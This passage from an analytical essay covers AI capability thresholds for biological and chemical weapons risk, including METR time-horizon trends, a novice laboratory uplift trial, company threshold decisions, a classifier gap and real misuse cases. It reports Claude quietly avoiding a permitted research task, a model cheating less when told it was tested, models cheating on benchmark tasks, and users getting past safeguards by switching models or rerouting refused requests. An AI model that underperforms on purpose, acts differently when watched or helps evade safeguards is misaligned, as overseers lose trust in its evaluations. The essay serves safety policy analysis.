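| Task length in human time | Chance of success if the odds are 16 hours ÷ length | Chance of success with a 16-hour half-life |
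|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 29% | 18% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 9% | 0.1% |

The curves nearly agree on tasks of up to 16 hours. At four working weeks, their predicted success rates differ about ninetyfold, and a weapons project would take longer than that. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This fits the first curve, which has a ratio of four, better than the half-life curve, which has a ratio of about three. But the evidence is weak, because METR (2026) reported that its fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

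### The trend and its error bars

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this trend more than any single horizon, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts every model's result in the same direction.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which lowered the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 to about 131 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress.

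The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR extended its tests again with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

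| Model | When METR reported the result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (released 2019) | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figures come from different versions of the suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The individual estimates are also rough. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the model had completed most of the suite and few very long tasks remained to test it. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human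 times for five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but people have to estimate or measure how long those tasks take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that half the professionals fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

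Models also cheat on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 found that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. The same report put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 61 hours. Their 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, with a much narrower interval of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. Testers have many more tasks of about that length, so the 80% horizon is a more precise estimate and a better basis for a threshold.

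Whether models have reached Anthropic's old checkpoint depends on which of these two figures is used. At a 50% success rate, the best public models of early 2026 had passed the top of the two-to-eight-hour range, but at 80% they had not reached the bottom. A threshold stated as a task length therefore needs a success rate too. A very strict rate wouldn't be practical, though. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

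The critic shash42 (2025) doubts the trend itself, arguing in *How to game the METR plot* that steady exponential growth follows almost automatically from fitting this kind of curve to models that each solve a few more tasks than the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, don't challenge the growth. They point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates aren't used to fit the curves. That answers part of the objection, although the choice of tasks still affects how large the gain from one model to the next looks.

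Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), partly because they could not rule out that a model with that horizon could cause catastrophic harm. Their central estimate was that models would reach it in mid-2029. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

### Does a time horizon measure planning?

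Shevlane and colleagues (2023) define a long-horizon planner as one that handles many interdependent steps in many domains, adapts to obstacles and adversaries, and doesn't rely heavily on trial and error. METR's task-length metric measures some of these traits well and others badly.

METR's measure of task length matches long-horizon planning most closely in requiring interdependent steps. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

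Models have also become better at adapting. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and sorted them by cause. Repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools caused 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. The most common cause of o1's failures, in 16 cases, was giving up too early. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model can learn to complete much longer tasks by persisting and recovering from mistakes, without becoming much better at making the initial plan.

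The fit is worst on trial and error. A programmer or a model can run code, read the error message and try again with almost nothing lost. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. They also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they were improving at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. Only five tasks in the original suite involved an adversary, and those required the model to write code that could withstand one, not to outwit anyone over several weeks.

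METR also based its human times on professionals who were new to each task. When contractors and regular maintainers worked on the same problems in METR's own software, the contractors took five to 18 times as long, and the models' results matched the predictions from the contractors' times. A 16-hour task by METR's measure might therefore take an experienced insider between one and three hours.

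Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's follow-up paper, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time strongly predicts success on METR's software tasks, but they cite studies that found only a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of office work. If long tasks in a field are no harder for a model than short ones, a time horizon for that field has little meaning.

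Even within software, equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty stays regular beyond 30 hours. A planning threshold for a weapons project would have to be in that range.

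METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them than the headline horizons would suggest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result bears more directly on planning, because designing a test means deciding what to aim for and foreseeing what could go wrong.

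Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on horizons extrapolated from other test scores. But a gap that large on research work inside AI companies suggests that the messiness of a task matters at least as much as its field.

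METR's results also depend on the scaffold. METR tries several on a small set of tasks and chooses one that suits the model. A good scaffold can keep a written plan, check each step and start again when something fails, and the 2023 definition would credit all of this to the model. An attacker who builds a better scaffold gets a longer horizon from the same model, so a threshold has to apply to the best system somebody could reasonably build around the model.

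A short time horizon is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't plan over long periods than a long one is that it can. METR's tasks are clean, forgiving of mistakes and in the field where models are strongest, so a model that fails at an afternoon of such work is unlikely to complete a year of messier work on its own. A company could have used that argument in a safety case in 2024. The argument is much weaker with horizons of a working week, and nobody has a test that shows how much longer the horizon would have to be for a model to complete the year of work.

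### Why better planning multiplies weapons risk

If a project has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one failed step ruins it, the chance of completing it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the person or model running the project notices each failure and retries that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance of completing the project then rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The improvement comes entirely from noticing failures and retrying, since each attempt still has a 90% chance of success.

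This calculation is optimistic in several ways. If the planner detects only half the failures, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole project 32% of the time. The result is the same if it detects every failure but can't fix half of them. The second case is realistic for current models, because a model that has failed a task once will often fail it again. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

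Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened in models that answer without reasoning first, although one model that did reason stayed fairly accurate after 100 turns. Asking a model to reconsider can introduce errors into correct work. If checking catches every failure but breaks 2% of the steps that were already right, the 20-step project succeeds 57% of the time instead of 82%.

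A 50% horizon can overstate the danger a model poses in a weapons project, mainly because a second try may not be available. A failed step could use up scarce material, attract the police or hurt the person attempting it. A planner that recovers well from software errors would lose much of its advantage and have to get more steps right the first time, which is why the 2023 definition's clause about trial and error matters. People also notice failures without help from AI. A well-organised group would gain less from a model's planning than a disorganised one, so the uplift depends on the group as well as the model.

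Planning and technical knowledge still reinforce each other. In an invented example, 19 of the 20 steps each have a 90% chance of success, but the last is a hard technical step that a novice gets right only 1% of the time. One model helps with planning, so the novice can retry every step once. Another provides technical help that raises the chance of success on the hard step to 10%. A third does both.

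| Help from the model | Chance of completing the project | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | |
| Planning only | 1.6% | about 12 times |
| Technical knowledge only | 1.4% | 10 times |
| Both | 16% | about 116 times |

The effects multiply because every step has to succeed. If a company set its limit at a 5% chance of completing the project, the first two models would fall below it and the third would far exceed it, although the third only combines the abilities of the other two. A company that tests planning and weapons knowledge separately, with a fixed threshold for each, could approve the third model for the same reasons as the other two.

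### A threshold for both abilities together

OpenAI's policy already includes one threshold that combines long-horizon planning with technical knowledge. One way for a model to reach the Critical level for biological risk is to complete the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a regulated or new biological threat by itself, using connected equipment. To do that, the model would need the technical knowledge and would have to run the whole project. The wording is useful because it describes an outcome, so nobody has to decide how many hours of planning are dangerous or how planning and knowledge combine.

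But the threshold comes very late, since a model that managed every step and asked its user to do one physical job would not meet it. Long-range Autonomy has the same gap, because it excludes models that a human directs. Someone with ordinary equipment who follows a model's instructions for months seems a more likely danger than a fully automated laboratory. OpenAI's High level could cover this person, since it applies to help that "enables" a novice to create a known threat. However, OpenAI's example tests check the model's information at five stages of the process and its ability to work with relevant tools. A model could do well at each stage and still lose track of the project between them, or do moderately well at each and compensate by noticing what had gone wrong.

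A threshold for the middle case might apply to any model that can guide a person with basic training through a whole project, choosing the next step and correcting failures as they occur. Testers could check this with a harmless project of similar length and structure, comparing people who use the model with people who don't. This would be the best evidence, but collecting it is slow. If horizons double every 3.6 months, by the end of a six-month trial the newest models would have about three times the horizon of the model in the trial.

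An easier option is to make the weapons threshold depend on planning. In the invented project, a company that limited the overall chance of success to 5% could accept a model that raised the chance of passing the hard step to 37% if no step could be retried. If a planner allowed one retry at every step, the company could accept only about 3% per attempt. The company would therefore lower the score at which its weapons tests trigger safeguards each time its models' 80% horizon passed a stated length. It could set those lengths only roughly, because nobody knows how many steps a real project has or how many of them allow a second try.

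OpenAI has a simpler version of such a rule, since a High rating in any tracked category triggers its report on autonomous harm. OpenAI also warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and Long-range Autonomy might get past the company's monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Both provisions concern a model acting by itself. An equivalent rule for misuse would apply whenever a company's models had become substantially better at planning, even if their scores on weapons questions hadn't changed. It would require the company to repeat its weapons tests as whole projects, with a person following the model's directions.

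## 2025 to 2026: evidence on whether models have crossed the weapons thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies acted because they could no longer confidently rule out that their models could help a novice obtain a weapon, although neither had shown that its model could do so.

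### Acting on doubt

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, although Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "an increasing risk" that coming models would reach the threshold. Opus 4 scored better on the company's tests, and Anthropic later said that as a result it "could no longer confidently rule out" the model helping people with a basic scientific or technical background to develop CBRN weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, that doubt was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic said it would keep testing, and might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

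OpenAI's wording was just as conditional. ChatGPT agent could operate a computer, research online and complete multi-step tasks, such as planning a holiday. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, OpenAI said the product might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and for the first time "decided to treat" a launch as High in this category.

A company can treat a threshold as crossed without having shown that its model crossed it. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate. If a trial finds that the model multiplies success by between 2.5 and 4, the model has crossed the threshold, and if the range is 0.8 to 1.5, it hasn't. A range of 0.7 to 3 leaves the question open, and the company still has to decide what to do. Anthropic's rule is to add the protections in that case, which is sensible because a needless safeguard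 does much less harm than a missing one.

But the rule makes the resulting label hard to interpret. A model can end up at ASL-3 because it is dangerous, or because its developer's tests are too imprecise to show that it isn't. Once the protections are in place, the developer also has less reason to pay for a study that would determine which is true.

### Question tests

Exam-style tests provide the evidence that is easiest to collect. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Of these questions, 172 require interpreting an image. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the other 107 and ranks the developers' own model among the best performers on them. The developers also used a similar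 test about pathogens that biosecurity experts had selected for their potential use in weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results in which frontier models outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

The experts' score of 21% is surprisingly low for a test that experts wrote, probably in part because test-takers have to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. A hypothetical expert who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 59%, two and a half times the expert's score, although it is only moderately better at judging any one statement. Beating experts on such a test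 is evidence of knowledge, but the size of the lead exaggerates the difference in knowledge.

Higher scores are also hard to interpret once models have outscored the experts, because nobody has established what score corresponds to a novice being able to make something in a laboratory. A company can use a low score to argue that its model lacks the knowledge, but a high score only removes that argument and doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold. At that point the test can no longer help set a threshold, even if the best models still get many questions wrong.

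### Novices at a computer

Planning trials come closer to the threat by having people use the model to complete a task. Anthropic's trials compare people who plan with the model's help to people who plan without it. This tests whether novices can get useful help from a model, but a plan that looks good on paper can still fail at the first step that requires hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies with human participants have stopped at planning or finding information, and that the few involving laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

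AI models have helped people most on tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code for several biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with either AI models or ordinary internet access. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Novices with models often matched or beat both the experts and the models working alone.

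The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the group without models scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, a difference too small to mean much. One test is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that gains on short questions carry over to longer work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

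Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They received goals and safety training but no methods, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

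The trial used the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous answers. These included the Opus 4 series, so the trial is directly relevant to the doubt that had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 a month earlier.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
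| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core-task success that the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core-task success that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse, with four successes against five, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. If a company had set its threshold at a threefold gain, this result would be evidence that the models were below it, but the result can't rule out a doubling.

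The group without AI provides the comparison that Google DeepMind's weapons threshold requires, but the ratio is so uncertain that any estimate of expected harm based on it would have a very wide range.

Far fewer people succeeded than the trial's planners had expected, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between groups. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the observed success rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

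The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. The estimated effect on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

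Partial progress matters because Anthropic's threshold describes an attacker with up to a year, while the trial gave each participant 156 hours, about a working month. Some participants who got further might have finished with more time. Others would have stayed stuck, because models helped least with the hardest work. The internet-only group was ahead at only one step, the completion of a DNA-assembly task, for which the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the right ones at about the same rate as those without them.

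The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, which makes it difficult to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Why high scores and small effects can both be true

A novice can fail at laboratory work even with help from a model that is excellent at answering questions. Experts write test questions that already include the relevant details in the right technical terms, and the test ends when the model answers. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's advice makes sense and then carry it out by hand.

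Hong and colleagues' records fit this explanation. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though some of the work depends on seeing whether cells look healthy. Those who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were at a disadvantage.

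A trial of this size can miss a large gain in knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a novice needs to find the right method and also needs the manual skill to carry it out. A model raises the chance of finding the method from 20% to 60%, but the chance of having the skill stays at 10%. The overall success rate triples, from 2% to 6%. In two groups of 77 people, the researchers would expect about 1.5 successes without the model and 4.6 with it, and they usually couldn't distinguish that difference from luck.

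Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers' safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing, as a barrier to building weapons, which may create a false sense of security. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that someone without a teacher can sometimes manage difficult practical work, and one such person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But one success in chemistry doesn't show how often novices would succeed in biology, and nobody counts the people who tried something similar and gave up.

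The laboratory trial partly supports them. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the core tasks in two months, and far more people than expected learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had assumed would be hard without a mentor. But the participants were given a working laboratory and supplies, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to set up and supply a laboratory and combine the tasks, and the trial did not test whether a model helps with either.

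### What the trial and the tests can miss

The trial measured what ordinary novices achieved with models after four hours of training in their use. A determined attacker might practise for months, or use software that breaks the work into steps and checks each answer. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and that biology-specific systems released since the trial make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis their participants failed at. By December 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. The result is decent evidence about typical users in 2025 but a poor basis for saying what current models can't do.

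Models may also hold back when they recognise a test or dislike a task. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) describes two examples from Anthropic's research. In the first, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but quietly avoided inventing new ones, and staff noticed three days later when they read its notes. In the second, researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, and it cheated less when they told it they were testing for cheating.

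Neither example involved weapons, but a weapons test gives a model similar reasons to hold back, because the questions resemble the ones its developer trains it to refuse. Testers can remove the refusals, but if the model still holds back in its answers, they may mistake that for ignorance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its misalignment assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

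Scores can also be too high. Anthropic had Claude review part of a draft of the same report, and one of Claude's criticisms was that some evaluations had leaked into training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill. For a weapons threshold, though, a score that is too low is more dangerous, because it could lead a developer to leave out safeguards the model needs.

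### Which thresholds the companies treat as met

Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In the 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a model it doesn't offer to the general public, Anthropic treated CB-1 as met. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

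That is a large change from 2025, when Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. OpenAI's High designation from July 2025 roughly matches Anthropic's CB-1, since both concern help with known weapons. The designations are still decisions about how to treat a model, and neither company has published a trial in which novices using its model clearly outperformed a control group in laboratory work.

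The evidence on novel weapons comes mostly from comparing models with specialists. *Section 2*, a digest of the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes a test in which the model had to predict what biological sequences do. On average, it outperformed three-quarters of a comparison group drawn from leading US specialists in machine learning for biology, but it did not consistently match the top tenth. This comparison leaves more room to measure improvement than an exam that models have already beaten. Two experts in chemical weapons defence questioned the model and found it a useful "force multiplier" that produced no novel insights, though two people's impressions are weak evidence that it never would.

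Anthropic's August report reached the same overall conclusion as the Mythos 5 card. According to Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. But the wording of the upper threshold had changed since the February report. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. It would have been hard to argue that the models were below the old one.

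The new wording is reasonable because a state programme that already employs experts may gain little from another competent assistant. thezvi agrees that substitution is the main route to worry about but objects to leaving out the others. Anthropic had argued that a single conversation was unlikely to help much because the models showed poor strategic judgement. thezvi replied that a single conversation could provide the one piece of knowledge a group might be missing. That objection seems right to me for groups that can already plan a project, while Anthropic's argument works better for groups that need a model to run one.

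### Forecasts of the risk

The laboratory trial also provided a rare test of forecasts. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Respondents to a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues had roughly doubled their forecast of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, assuming a fivefold uplift. The trial found no such uplift, so their higher forecast doesn't apply to the models of mid-2025. It may still apply to later models, although people who were this wrong about an eight-week trial could also be badly wrong about outbreaks.

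According to thezvi, Anthropic gave rough odds for novel weapons in August 2026. It put the chance that any one well-resourced actor attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%. It put the chance that an existing weapon is released, deliberately or accidentally, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates that thezvi cites, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, match the result for ten such actors.

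The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic also wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it anticipated that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. A 0.2% yearly chance of an event ten times as damaging has twice the expected damage of Anthropic's example. Rating such a risk "low" makes sense only if the rating refers to likelihood, or if AI is responsible for a small part of the total.

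thezvi thinks the odds are too low, particularly for states that believe they could succeed, and points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. The inputs are also connected. An actor that expects to succeed is more likely to try, so a model that doubled the chance of success might also double the number of attempts, which would quadruple the risk. The four-hundredfold range leaves plenty of room for that, but it also means that the estimate can't distinguish a small danger from a very serious one.

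### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's low rating for known weapons depends on its safeguards, because it no longer argues that its models lack the ability. The August report disclosed a large gap in those safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

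When Anthropic found the problem, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about novices, who are likely to ask for what they want, but less so about anyone skilled enough to make a dangerous project look like ordinary science.

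Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that other undiscovered gaps had become more likely, and raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". A few contractors had also obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks' access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers.

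### Five cases from real use

Tests and trials can show how much a model could help someone, but not whether people with worrying projects are seeking that help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of people, institutions and countries. In every case, the users had got around its ban on access from certain regions. None of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models.

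One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set it up to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies if Claude would refuse them, so the effect of the block was partly to move the request elsewhere.

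In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical. If that is right, the safeguards considerably reduced the uplift without stopping the project.

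In the case most relevant to planning, a customer of an account reseller used Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application for work with live viruses. It included the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A grant application is still far from a finished project, but Opus 5 did planning that tests of separate technical questions don't measure, and the customer apparently had access to the laboratory needed to carry out the work.

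The remaining two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones, and said the goal was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers mostly did not intervene because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

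These cases can't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without it. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and outsiders can't check its account. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers persistently seek access to its models, but not as evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

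The thresholds don't match the users Anthropic found. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level both describe attackers with little training, and the largest trials also focus on such people. The users Anthropic found were working scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes. Their requests look like legitimate research because most such requests are legitimate. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones by the text alone, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to vet users.

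## 2025 to 2026: governments write thresholds into law

In 2023, a company's capability threshold was a voluntary commitment, and ignoring it broke no law. California can now fine a company for ignoring its own threshold, New York's version of the rule starts on 1 January 2027, and the European Union can order a dangerous model off the market. In all three places, the company still decides how capable a model must be before the threshold applies.

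### Weapons and planning in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

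An appendix to the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, lists 14 model capabilities that may create systemic risk. One is CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". Another is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Both abilities appear in the Code under nearly the same names as in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list.

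The Code treats weapons and planning differently. Signatories consult the list of capabilities when they look for risks, but they set thresholds for the risks. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These include a risk specific to weapons but none specific to planning, and the description of loss of control mentions self-replication, deception and power-seeking but not planning. A signatory can include planning in its threshold for another risk, but the Code doesn't require it to.

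The Code covers more weapons risks than most company policies do. Its CBRN risk includes the "acquisition" of weapons or materials as well as their design, development, release and use, so it covers helping someone obtain an existing weapon, which most companies had dropped from their policies by 2025. It also includes models that significantly increase the impact attackers could achieve, so it covers help for people who are already experts.

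### What Measure 4.1 asks for

The Code's term for a threshold is "systemic risk tier". Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They may use another criterion only for risks outside the four that the Code names.

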